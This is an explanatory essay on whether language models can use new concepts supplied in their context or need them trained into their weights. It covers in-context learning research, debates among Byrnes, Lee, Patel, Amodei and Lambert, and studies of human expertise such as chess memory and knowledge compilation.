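# Whether new concepts must be trained into a model's weights or can be held in its context

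## What it means for a concept to be in the weights or in the context

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, usually an answer to what a user has typed. Its abilities depend on its training, during which software adjusted billions of numbers inside it, and on the text it is given when it answers. It can answer a question about aspirin mostly from its training, but if the question is about a compound that a company invented last week, someone has to paste in the data sheet.

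Few people dispute that supplying a single fact in a model's context can substitute for training the model on it, but there is less agreement about concepts. Some researchers hold that a model cannot make a deep discovery with an idea it has only just read about, because discovery requires a fluency with the idea that comes only from practice, which for a model means training. Others think that enough text might suffice if the model is capable enough. Judging between these views requires a few technical terms and a workable account of what it means to have a concept.

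### Weights, tokens and the context window

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Barolo (2026) locates a model's "knowledge" in the weights in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model answering questions applies what it has learned and learns nothing more. A model whose weights are kept fixed is called a frozen model. Its developers can also change the weights by training it further on new material, which is called fine-tuning.

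Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. In every layer, the attention mechanism updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "I deposited money at the". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one token, which the program adds to the text before running the model again.

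A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in a single forward pass. It can get around this by writing down intermediate results. For example, to multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then read both results back and add them to get 408. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought.

A model's context is everything it can read while it produces an answer: the user's question, any documents, and its own reasoning so far. Its maximum length is called the context window. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists windows of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in May 2020 and 1,000,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A thick textbook fits easily in the larger window, so the objection that a new field of science is too long to put in a prompt is now much weaker. But *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes "context rot",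 a decline in the quality of reasoning as the context grows, which often leaves the effective window much smaller than the advertised one. Longer contexts also cost more money. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so according to Barolo the computation grows with the square of the length, and doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

In-context learning is a change in what a model can do that comes from its context alone, with no change to its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term in a similarly broad sense, for any adaptation to a given context, and traces it to a narrower definition from 2020, in which a model uses knowledge from its training to work out a new task from the context. The narrower definition is useful because it mentions that prior knowledge. A model with random weights could do nothing with a definition in its context, because it would not know the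 words. A concept "in the context" therefore always depends on concepts in the weights, and the dispute is about whether the new part must be trained into the weights too.

One can check where that new part is by removing the text. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that come with the specialist material needed to solve them. Without the material, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

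### Names, rules and fluent concepts

Some things are much harder to learn from the context than others. A fact is the easiest. If a prompt gives a project's code name as Heron, a model asked for the name a page later only has to find the word and copy it. A rule such as "in this document, put the year first in every date" is harder, because the model must apply it to cases that the text does not list. Still, a person could follow such a rule for years by checking a note on the wall, without ever memorizing it.

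Having a concept, in the sense that matters for discovery, takes much more than being able to look up its definition. A mathematician who has the concept of a prime number can test whether 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), but she also builds further ideas out of primes, says "let p be a prime" without stopping to recall what that means, and suspects that primes are involved in problems that do not mention them. This ability to use a concept quickly and correctly within larger tasks, without restating its definition, is called fluency. Psychologists who study skill explain how people develop it using terms such as chunks (groups of elements that a practised person takes in as one unit) and knowledge compilation (the shift, through practice, from consulting a rule to acting directly).

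Fluency has outward signs that an experimenter can look for in a model without deciding whether the model "really understands" anything.

Speed is the easiest to measure. For a model it means the amount of reasoning it writes before a correct answer, and whether it can answer with none at all. Then there is correct use inside a larger task, where the concept has to compete for room with everything else. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult reasoning tests, has a good example of this going wrong. The task invents arithmetic operators and a rule for stringing several of them together. OpenAI's o3-mini explained the stringing rule correctly, then met a string of three operators in a longer expression and left out the last. It had the rule and lost its grip on it under load. (People drop terms from long sums too, so a single slip is weak evidence; what counts is how often it happens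 compared with familiar operators.)

The other two signs are harder to test and probably more informative. One is that the model uses the concept without being prompted to, when the definition is somewhere in its context. The other is that it recognizes where the concept applies, including in problems stated in quite different words.

All of these tests measure behaviour, because finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model can use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, showed models long sequences of ordinary words generated by a random walk over a hidden grid, with one word per square. The models' internal representations came to mirror the layout of the grid. Yet when the task was to work out from a few examples a rule such as "go to the word two squares down" and apply it to a new word, the open-weights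 models (those whose weights anyone can download) were right only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid, and mostly did worse elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal part in the model's response, and "inert" if it is present but unused. Some of the same models passed 75% when the prompt listed the grid's coordinates, so they were much better at using a structure that was stated outright than one they had to pick up from examples.

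### A worked example

Take an invented operation, written ◇, with the definition

a◇b = 2a + b.

The operation ◇ doubles the number on the left, then adds the number on the right, so 3◇4 = 6 + 4 = 10. In (1◇2)◇(3◇1), the brackets come first. They give 1◇2 = 4 and 3◇1 = 7, so the result is 4◇7 = 8 + 7 = 15.

With ordinary addition it makes no difference where the brackets go. With ◇ it does:

(a◇b)◇c = 2(2a + b) + c = 4a + 2b + c

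a◇(b◇c) = 2a + (2b + c) = 2a + 2b + c

The two results differ by 2a, so they agree only when a = 0.

Everything so far follows from the definition by school algebra, and models have been good at this kind of reasoning for a while. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) has 25 rules for made-up operations, most of them about a line long, with ten questions on each. Among models from two years ago, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 88.8% correctly, GPT-4o 86.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model of modest size, 93.2%. On puzzles that also came with their rules in the prompt, o1-preview scored only 36.8%, but this is weak evidence that new rules are the problem, since the puzzles require a long search whether or not their rules are new.

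The multipliers 4, 2 and 1 in 4a + 2b + c are the place values of a three-digit numeral in binary, which writes numbers with only the digits 0 and 1. Adding a digit d to the end of a binary numeral doubles its value n and adds d, giving 2n + d, which is n◇d. So ◇ appends a digit, and a chain of ◇ over binary digits, with the brackets gathered to the left, gives the value of the numeral they form. For example, (1◇0)◇1 = 2◇1 = 5, and 101 is five in binary. Similarly, ((1◇1)◇0)◇1 = 13, and 1101 is thirteen.

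A person who has seen this can do things that a person with only the definition cannot do, or does slowly. They can tell whether a left-bracketed chain of twenty 0s and 1s is odd or even by looking at the last digit, and they can work out that a chain of ten 1s equals 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, without carrying out any of the nine operations. The noticing test also applies here. Without mentioning ◇, a tester can describe a machine that receives a binary numeral one digit at a time and has to keep track of its value so far, then check whether the model remarks that the machine computes ◇ at every step.

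A model can follow the definition without seeing the link to binary. *KORGym* (2025), a set of games for testing reasoning, uses R for the rule in the prompt and K for background knowledge from training, and adds a factor for how much K helps or hurts. The sums above need R and a little arithmetic. The binary reading needs R and a piece of K that every current model has met many times. K can also hurt, since a reader used to + and × may move the brackets without thinking, which gives a wrong answer with ◇.

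### How new is new?

This makes ◇ a slightly misleading test case. Applied to binary digits, ◇ is close to a new name for an old idea, and a model that recognizes the old idea can use skills it learned in training. The model might therefore look fluent within seconds, but that would be little evidence that the context can supply a concept the weights lack.

For a reader who has never met binary, ◇ combines two familiar ideas, doubling and adding, in a new way. Much apparently new material is of this kind. Dou and colleagues made the content of CL-bench new by inventing it, altering real material, or choosing subjects so specialised or recent that little about them would have reached the training data. These are sensible precautions against memorised answers, but they don't establish how much the material's ideas differ from familiar ones. The legal code of a fictional country, for example,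 can be wholly invented and still use statutes, precedents and appeals.

The difficult case is an idea that existing concepts can express only at great length. Strictly speaking, anyone can eliminate an explicit definition: wherever ◇ appears, write "twice the first plus the second". What matters is how long the result gets. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* defines some of its invented operators by means of other invented operators, and stacks like that grow fast. Suppose that each concept in a stack mentions the one beneath it twice. Spelled out in old terms, the tenth concept contains 1,024 mentions of the idea at the bottom, and the twentieth contains 1,048,576, which is more than a window of a million tokens can hold. The twenty definitions themselves would fit on a page. So the context has ample room for the concepts and none for their translation into familiar language. Anyone who wants to work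 at the top of the stack has to treat the nineteenth concept as a thing with properties of its own, and stop unpacking it. That is fluency again, and here there is no old fluency to borrow. (Some scientific concepts may be worse still, having picked up their meaning over decades of use without anybody writing down a definition that captures it.)

### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that context is never enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook of an entirely new science in a model's context without changing its weights. He asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not".

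A weaker form of the view that concepts must be in the weights is that context suffices, but less efficiently or only for smaller steps. Even *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* grants that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and that future models might match what a sealed-off community of human geniuses could do in a minute, as opposed to a hundred years. An NVIDIA post for developers says that transformers, the type of network behind these models, handle long contexts inefficiently. It contrasts them with a student who has forgotten the opening words of a first lecture on machine learning but kept the intuition. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on models that keep notes for themselves, argues that the notes can supply missing information, but that real gains in intelligence come only with the next trained model.

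The strong form is a universal negative, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The frozen model would have to build further ideas on a concept of the difficult kind, not just recognise a familiar concept such as binary under another name. Failures by present models cannot prove the strong form, since the next model may succeed. Testing the weak form requires measurements, and its two halves predict different results. If the difficulty is the amount of computation needed, more reasoning should produce the same results, and success should keep rising as a model writes more. If the difficulty is the size of the conceptual step, success should fall as the number of interlocking new concepts rises, however much the model writes. Cheaper hardware could make the extra computation less expensive, but a limit on step size would mean that somebody has to retrain the model partway through a long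 piece of research.

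## The argument that discovery needs concepts in the weights

Byrnes's textbook of an alien science is part of a longer argument about what machines could discover on their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Byrnes takes the phrase literally and imagines sealing the data centre off from the world, giving its inhabitants a virtual environment, and opening the doors after the equivalent of 100 years. If the inhabitants were human geniuses, he would expect to find new fields of science and new schools of philosophy.

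To do the same, language models with fixed weights would have to work with sciences that did not exist during their training. The textbook makes this easier, since somebody else has already invented the science and written it down. Byrnes reasons that if a model cannot work with the finished book, it could not invent such a field and then build on it for decades. The thought experiment also assumes that the whole book fits in the context, so a longer context window would not answer his argument.

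He argues that no set of scratchpads could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5. Neither comparison is quite fair, because people who think that context may be enough have in mind models that already reason well and know a great deal, which GPT-2 did not. A trained physicist with excellent notes on an unfamiliar subfield would be a closer comparison than a teenager.

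In a comment below his essay, Byrnes stated the claim more precisely. He argued that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if all or nearly all of them are in its weights, and that they are there because the training data used them properly many times. If a prompt contained many complex, interrelated concepts, none of which appeared in the training data, he expects that models would "crash and burn".

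A single invented operation such as ◇ would not test his claim, because the claim concerns many concepts that depend on one another, and "nearly all" allows for a few new ones in the prompt. He does not explain why a textbook in the context would not be enough, since a good textbook also uses its concepts properly many times, in proofs and worked examples. He needs the further claim that a thousand correct uses in the context help a model less than the same thousand uses in training. He offers his view as opinion and reports no experiment with such a textbook.

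### A separate claim about imitation

The title of Byrnes's essay refers to a different problem, that of imitating a system that keeps learning. A deep Q network is a program that learns to play Atari games from scratch by changing its own weights. Suppose that developers train a transformer to predict the network's moves over a million rounds of learning, and then freeze the transformer's weights. To continue the imitation, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the network's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, even if the transformer can write a long chain of thought, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm turns into is to run it.

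A reader asked Byrnes whether in-context learning falls short because it approximates Bayesian inference poorly or because it runs out of room. Byrnes replied that Bayesian inference, which weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence, is only as good as its list of hypotheses, and that the right hypothesis here is far outside that list, whatever the size of the context. He also holds a broader version of the claim, which covers models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) as well as by imitation.

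This is a separate claim from the one about concepts, because a model could fail at one task and succeed at the other. It might read the alien textbook and do good work with it, yet be very bad at predicting how a deep Q network improves. So a model's failure to imitate learning algorithms in context would not show that it can't use new concepts. Success could count against Byrnes, though, because a frozen model that could reproduce a long course of learning within its context could presumably become fluent in new concepts there too.

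### Hunches, temporary workers and saxophones

The journalist Timothy B. Lee reaches a similar conclusion in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026). He pasted five paragraphs of an unpublished essay from 2012 into ChatGPT, which guessed two other writers. When he added four more paragraphs, it named him but could not point to any phrase or habit that identified him. People also have a lot of knowledge that they use but cannot fully put into words. Lee argues that models acquire most or all of their knowledge of this kind in training, and that once their weights are frozen they are much worse at learning new patterns, such as the style of an unfamiliar writer.

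For Lee this matters because he suspects that original insights begin as hunches. He often becomes convinced of something well before he can prove it, and has to turn the idea over for hours or days before he can explain it. Scientists, he thinks, form hunches in the same way while they watch their experiments, and a model with frozen weights has no reliable way to do so. (He calls this view of insight a strong hunch of his own.)

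Lee compares today's AI agents, models that use tools and files to work through long tasks, to an office that gets a new temporary worker every week. Each worker arrives with general training in the profession and spends the last hours of the week writing notes for the next. This would be fine for a receptionist or a plumber, but useless in jobs where a newcomer needs months to become helpful. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write a few lines of code. An agent that restarts with an empty context can rely only on its files, which leave out anything it could not put into words in the previous session.

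Lee himself raises the objection that a model reads in seconds what takes a person hours, so it can go through the cycle of reading, acting and writing notes hundreds of times while a person does so once. He grants that agents may get further than his imaginary office would, but he still expects people to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

Lee makes two arguments. The first is that models lose their hunches when a session ends, which would stop mattering if a whole project fitted in one context. The second is that models hardly form new hunches from their context. Lee needs the second argument to rebut anyone who proposes longer contexts, but he gives less evidence for it.

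Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who had spent over 100 hours trying to build tools for his show with language models, gave the best-known version of the complaint about notes. He imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone once. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he still argued that even infinitely many students could not together write a text that would let the next one play well on a first try, so the experience has to accumulate in a brain at some point.

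The saxophone is unusually hard to teach through text. Playing depends on lips, breath and fingers, and a sentence can't convey how much pressure to use, whereas a mathematician's notes and proofs are already text. Patel allows for some of this, since he expects summaries to work worst outside software engineering. He also gives a software example, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an improvement they had worked out together because the summary that replaced their earlier conversation omitted the reason for it. But the full conversation did contain the reason, so the failure was in the summary.

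Patel also reports an experience that is in tension with Lee's second argument. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph are good. He thinks the model has picked up a subtle understanding of his preferences and style, which it loses when the session ends. This is one user's impression of a modest skill, but it looks a lot like unspoken knowledge acquired from context alone.

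### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in steps, and Patel is mainly concerned with office jobs. Assembled from all three, it goes roughly like this:

1. A deep discovery builds on concepts that the discoverer forms in the course of the work.
2. Building on a new concept requires fluency with it.
3. Fluency comes from practice that changes the learner lastingly.
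4. Context cannot supply that change.

It follows that a model whose weights stay fixed throughout the work cannot make a deep discovery. The words "throughout the work" are needed because, as another of Byrnes's readers pointed out, developers could freeze a copy of a system that had learned a field by updating its weights. That copy would still know the field.

Histories of discoveries by people and machines bear on the first premise. Some important results may only combine ideas that were already in the textbooks, and the argument doesn't apply to those. The argument becomes circular, however, if a discovery counts as shallow just because a frozen model made it, since no evidence could then count against it. Testing the argument therefore requires deciding in advance what a "deep" discovery must contain, for example a stack of new concepts that later steps rely on.

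Evidence for the second premise would come from records of how discoverers worked and tests of how far a model gets when it keeps going back to a definition. A patient reasoner who restates the definition at every step might eventually make the discovery, in which case fluency would make discovery easier but not be strictly necessary.

Psychologists have studied the third premise in people, but their results may not carry over to machines. *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good*, an essay on models that keep notes for themselves, puts human working memory at around ten objects. If that is right, people may need lasting changes in the brain partly because they cannot hold a page of new definitions in mind while they think. A model can hold that page, and the rest of the book, in its context. Research on experts could then describe a workaround for a small working memory, which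 a system with a large one might not need.

The fourth premise is about models, so testing it requires experiments that measure how well models use unfamiliar systems of concepts given in a prompt, and whether they do better after training on the same material.

The word "lastingly" is ambiguous. If it means "in the weights", the fourth premise is true by definition, but the third becomes the claim that fluency requires a change of weights, which is the point in dispute. If it means only that the change must last as long as the project does, the third premise is much easier to accept, but the fourth needs evidence, because text in a context can also last that long if the window is big enough.

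### The case that context may be enough

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that training has already given models far broader knowledge than any person has. Models also learn in context, which he compared to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He noted that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. He said training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, but that he did not know for sure.

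Amodei's best example is programming. Patel objected that code is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase into the context gives a model everything a new employee spends six months learning, then programming is a job in which context replaces learning at work. He also said that few users of Claude Code complain that the model is unfamiliar with their code.

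That is a reasonable answer to Patel but a weaker one to Byrnes. A company's codebase contains many private details, but it consists mostly of functions, databases and tests, and the training data included thousands of those. The example supports the view that context can supply a lot of new information to a model that already has the concepts. Amodei's own doubts, which he calls small, are about tasks whose results are hard to verify, and one of his examples is a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. He also runs a company that sells these models, so his report of what customers complain about is not independent evidence.

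Patel asked about reports that models get worse as contexts grow. Amodei said making contexts longer is an engineering problem. A model may degrade when developers train it on short contexts and then serve it with long ones, and serving long ones requires storing the numbers the model has computed for all the earlier tokens. He thought the industry also had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though he expected to get most of the way without it.

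Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to the comparison with humans. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he complains that Patel wants models to resemble people. He compares the AI industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' plane to a 737. He argues that language model systems will learn continually, though not as humans do. He points out that models already pick up subtle context very fast, and he expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

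If Lambert is right, the third premise mistakes the human route to fluency for the only one. Aircraft fly without flapping, so his point is a fair warning against arguing from brains to machines. But it doesn't establish whether another route exists in this case, and one of his examples, an improved memory feature in ChatGPT, falls far short of a new science. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted alongside Lambert in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that models without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. Byrnes could accept that claim without changing his mind about discovery.

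*Prosaic Continual Learning* has the most concrete proposal. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its context from then on, and saves detailed documentation to a disk, where later sessions can look things up. Developers could train this note-writing skill directly by rewarding a model for how well a fresh copy performs with its notes, minus a penalty for length. In the essay's example, the model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of memories each, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the company might have released a better model, which would compress the notes and continue working from them.

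The essay presents its training method as an untested sketch, and it is mainly about practical work. For discovery the important detail is what goes into the new model. If developers train it in the usual way and only hand it the old notes, a concept that its predecessor invented is still just text in a context, and Byrnes's objection is untouched. If they train the concept in, they have conceded that concepts must reach the weights, and disagree with him only about how often. The new model also comes from outside, which the sealed data centre does not allow. (Byrnes further believes that a closed group of models could not train useful new concepts into their own weights. That is a claim about retraining, and he could be wrong about it and right about context.)

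A better proposal, from a comment under Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is that reinforcement learning in enough different environments might teach models the general skill of entering a strange situation, taking notes and working things out. A model could then learn each new concept from its context. This would avoid the difficulty about new models, because nobody would have to train each concept into the weights. Here the two sides do contradict each other, since Byrnes makes the broader claim that no form of training can teach a frozen model to substitute for continual learning.

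### How much experience fits in a window

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how much work experience contexts of various lengths could hold. For screen recordings it assumed 250 tokens per image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. For text it assumed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. It rounded the total up to 100,000 a day. The rest is division:

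| Context length | Continuous screen recording | Reading and thinking as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 40 million tokens | 22 hours | 400 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days | about 274 years |

By Epoch AI's figures, 1 million tokens hold about half an hour of screen recording, 10 million hold around six hours, and 10 billion hold eight months. The eight months are of continuous recording, so in eight-hour days, 10 billion tokens would hold 694 days of work. Epoch AI also describes 40 million tokens of text as "multiple months" of experience, although by its own assumptions they would cover more than a year.

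At the same rate, 100 years of one person's reading and thinking come to about 3.7 billion tokens. Each inhabitant of the sealed data centre could therefore fit a century into a context window of 10 billion tokens. Such a window would be hard to build. It would be 10,000 times longer than a window of a million tokens, and without some shortcut, attention would need 100 million times as many comparisons. Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, but Lee observed in 2026 that leading models had been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, decided not to release it because of the cost.

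Storage is also the easier half of the problem. The table measures only how much of a record would fit in the window, but Byrnes had already put the complete record there and doubted what the model could do with it. Epoch AI acknowledges that models can become incoherent well before their windows are full, for instance when running a simulated vending machine business, and that text may lose much of what makes a worker skilled. It suggests that models could use idle time to reorganise what they have stored, or keep experience as learned numbers instead of words.

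### Information and knowledge

One reader asked Byrnes why it doesn't count as learning when a model with frozen weights is told a favourite colour, records it in a database, and can look it up at any later time. The reader added that the database could in principle come to hold the usable knowledge of 1,000 textbooks that nobody has written yet, and that Byrnes would still refuse to call the system a continual learner.

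Byrnes replied that people can call it whatever they like. He uses "real" continual learning to mean acquiring new ways of conceiving of the world, which he calls knowledge, and not only information about what is going on in it. His examples are the human brain and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games by playing against itself. Both can start with almost no skill and become experts by building on what they have already learned, and both can work out things that nobody has shown them.

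Byrnes is clearly right about the favourite colour. It is a bare fact, and the model already knew what colours and preferences were. His distinction is less useful for the 1,000 textbooks. The reader stipulated that the knowledge in the database was usable, and if a model could solve new problems with it and extend it, there would be little point in insisting that it was only information. If the model could quote the books but failed whenever a problem needed several of their concepts at once, that would be the difference Byrnes is talking about. Neither of them can settle this by definition, but testing could start with one such textbook and a set of problems that its writers had withheld.

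## How practice turns rules into recognition in human experts

The third premise of the argument for weights is that fluency comes from practice that lastingly changes the learner. This premise rests on evidence about people, much of which psychologists have collected from chess players. Chess is convenient to study because its rules fit on a page and the whole position is on the board, so a master and a beginner watching the same game have the same information.

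### What chess masters see

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for differences in how strong and weak chess players think. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, report that he found no large differences in how many moves players considered or how far ahead they looked. Good moves occurred to the masters, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. He did find a large difference in memory. After looking at a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds or less, masters and grandmasters could put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares.

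Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. Some boards showed positions from published games, and others had the same pieces scattered at random. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
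|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random | under 4 | under 4 | under 4 |

The master did worse than de Groot's masters had, and complained about positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On the nine positions with no exchange under way, he got 81% of the pieces right, against 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. He recognized four of the nine games but scored barely higher on those (83%) than on the others (79%), so he wasn't just remembering famous games.

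Since the master lost his advantage on random boards, Chase and Simon concluded that his memory was ordinary and that he was remembering groups of pieces, or chunks. If a person can hold about five chunks and recalls 20 pieces, each chunk must contain about four. To find the chunks, they timed the pauses between the pieces players put down. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to defend one another, stand side by side, or share a colour and type. Pieces on either side of a longer pause were related little more often than by chance. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, standard arrangements around a castled king, or familiar clusters of pieces of one colour.

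They had wrongly predicted that all three players would recall the same number of chunks and differ only in chunk size. The master's chunks were larger at first (3.8 pieces in his first chunk from a middle game, against the beginner's 2.4), but he also recalled more of them, 7.7 against 5.3.

Stronger chess players keep a small advantage even on random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them. The advantage was roughly one extra piece for every 400 points on the chess rating scale, compared with about five on real positions. The exception was the original study, in which the beginner recalled about three pieces and the master about two. That study had only one player at each level, and each recalled just two random middle-game boards, but textbooks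 repeated for decades that experts lose their whole advantage on random material.

Gobet and Simon think masters recall random boards somewhat better than beginners mainly because they know so many patterns that a few appear there by chance. In their computer simulations, recall of random boards also improved as the program learned more chunks from real games. So experts can have an advantage on apparently new material because some of it is familiar. The same difficulty came up with the invented operation ◇, which doubles the number on its left and adds the number on its right. A reader who knows binary can partly recognize it.

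The original theory also had trouble explaining how much experts can remember. In *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), a master practised until he could recall nine boards at once, with as many as 160 pieces in the right places. If he could hold only seven chunks, each would have needed about 23 pieces, nearly a whole middle-game position. Gobet and Simon proposed that experts also have templates, larger patterns with slots for the parts that vary. According to *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018), a template might have a fixed core of about 12 pieces, and a slot can hold a piece, a square or a familiar chunk. Templates also link to what players know about playing such positions.

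Some psychologists doubt that familiar patterns fully explain chess expertise. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang's argument that strategic concepts also help. One example is the "bad bishop", a bishop on squares of the same colour as several pawns. Two boards with bad bishops can look nothing alike, so an expert who spots both is recognizing a concept in unfamiliar surroundings. That skill is much closer to what a scientist needs than a good memory for specific arrangements of pawns.

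### From a stated rule to a direct action

These experiments compare people who already have the skill with people who don't. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed a theory of how practice takes a learner from one state to the other. He argued that a learner first has only facts about a skill. She keeps the stated rule in working memory, the small store for whatever a person is currently thinking about, and uses general problem-solving habits to work out what the rule requires. This works for almost any rule, but it is slow and takes up much of working memory.

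Anderson recorded a student learning the side-angle-side postulate in geometry, which says that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student paused again and again, reread the postulate and matched its parts to the diagram one by one. After four more problems, two of which used the postulate, he began "Right off the top of my head" and named it almost at once. He no longer recited it or went through its parts. This is one student thinking aloud, so it illustrates the theory better than it tests it. (Anderson himself put the time needed to become reasonably good at any significant cognitive skill at 100 hours or more.)

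He called the change knowledge compilation and divided it into two processes. Composition merges steps that regularly follow one another. Proceduralization builds the facts needed for those steps into the action itself, so that the person no longer has to recall them. In his example, a person phoning Mary at first recalls her number and dials it one digit after another. After enough calls, the person dials 432-2815 without having to recall it first, and some people can no longer recite a number they can still dial.

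The operation ◇ can go through the same stages. Anderson wrote skills as rules with a condition and an action. A beginner who has just read the definition and wants to work out 3◇4 might use two of them:

- IF the goal is to find x◇y, and the definition starts with doubling the left number, THEN double x.
- IF x is now doubled, and the definition continues with adding the right number, THEN add y.

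After some practice, composition merges them:

- IF the goal is to find x◇y, and the definition is to double the left number and add the right one, THEN answer 2x + y.

Proceduralization then removes the definition from the condition:

- IF the goal is to find x◇y, THEN answer 2x + y.

Someone with this last rule does not consult the definition and could forget it without getting slower. Longer sequences can shrink too: if every round of practice merges neighbouring steps in pairs, eight steps become four, then two, then one. Working memory limits this merging, because a merged rule can apply only if everything in its condition fits in working memory at once.

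However, composition can merge only steps that the learner already takes. A person might get extremely quick at long chains of ◇ and never notice their connection with binary numerals. Compilation explains speed and the ability to use ◇ inside a larger calculation, but it explains much less about how people recognize ◇ in a problem that does not mention it.

Anderson also gave a reason why people do not build new rules into action straight away. A faulty procedure is much harder to correct than a faulty fact. Suppose a gullible child hears that if you want something, you can assume it has already happened. If that became a rule of action, the child would never try to get anything. The child would soon find it contradicted and discard it if it were only a stated belief. Early versions of a scientific concept are often wrong, so this is a reason to keep a new concept as text for a while, in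 people and probably in machines.

### Remembering solved cases

On a rival theory, the rule never changes and people come to remember the answers. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, assumed that a person who attends to a problem stores that encounter as a separate memory, and that seeing the problem again calls up the earlier encounters. The person applies the rule at the same time and uses whichever answer comes first. As memories accumulate, the fastest is likely to come back sooner, until the person answers from memory every time. Children learn to add in roughly this way, counting at first and later just knowing that 4 + 3 is 7.

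The theory predicts how fast people should improve. If N is the number of times they have practised, the time per answer should follow a power law:

time = a + bN^(−c)

Here a is the fastest time they can reach, b is how much longer their first answer takes, and c sets the rate of learning. Most of the gain comes early. For example, with a = 500 milliseconds, b = 1,000 and c = 0.5, the first answer takes 1,500 milliseconds, the fourth 1,000, the sixteenth 750 and the sixty-fourth 625.

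Logan tested this on alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. The task is a good model of a new notation because everyone knows the alphabet but hardly anyone has done sums with it. At first, people check E + 5 = K by counting through F, G, H, I and J, then answer that it is false. They typically take about a second, plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter counted. Participants practised 80 equations 72 times each over twelve sessions.

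With practice, the extra time per letter shrinks, as it would if people stopped counting and remembered that E + 5 is J. Psychologists still disagree about this explanation, and some think that people keep counting but do it too fast to notice. Timothy Rickard used similar made-up arithmetic and found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem.

This kind of learning is very narrow. Logan asked people to decide whether strings of four letters were English words, and showed them some of the strings 16 times. They became much faster on the repeated strings, including the meaningless ones, but only slightly faster on new ones. Rickard likewise found that improvement in his tasks was highly specific to the practised problems. But his results count against the details of Logan's theory, because response times followed a power law within each method,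 calculating or remembering, but not overall.

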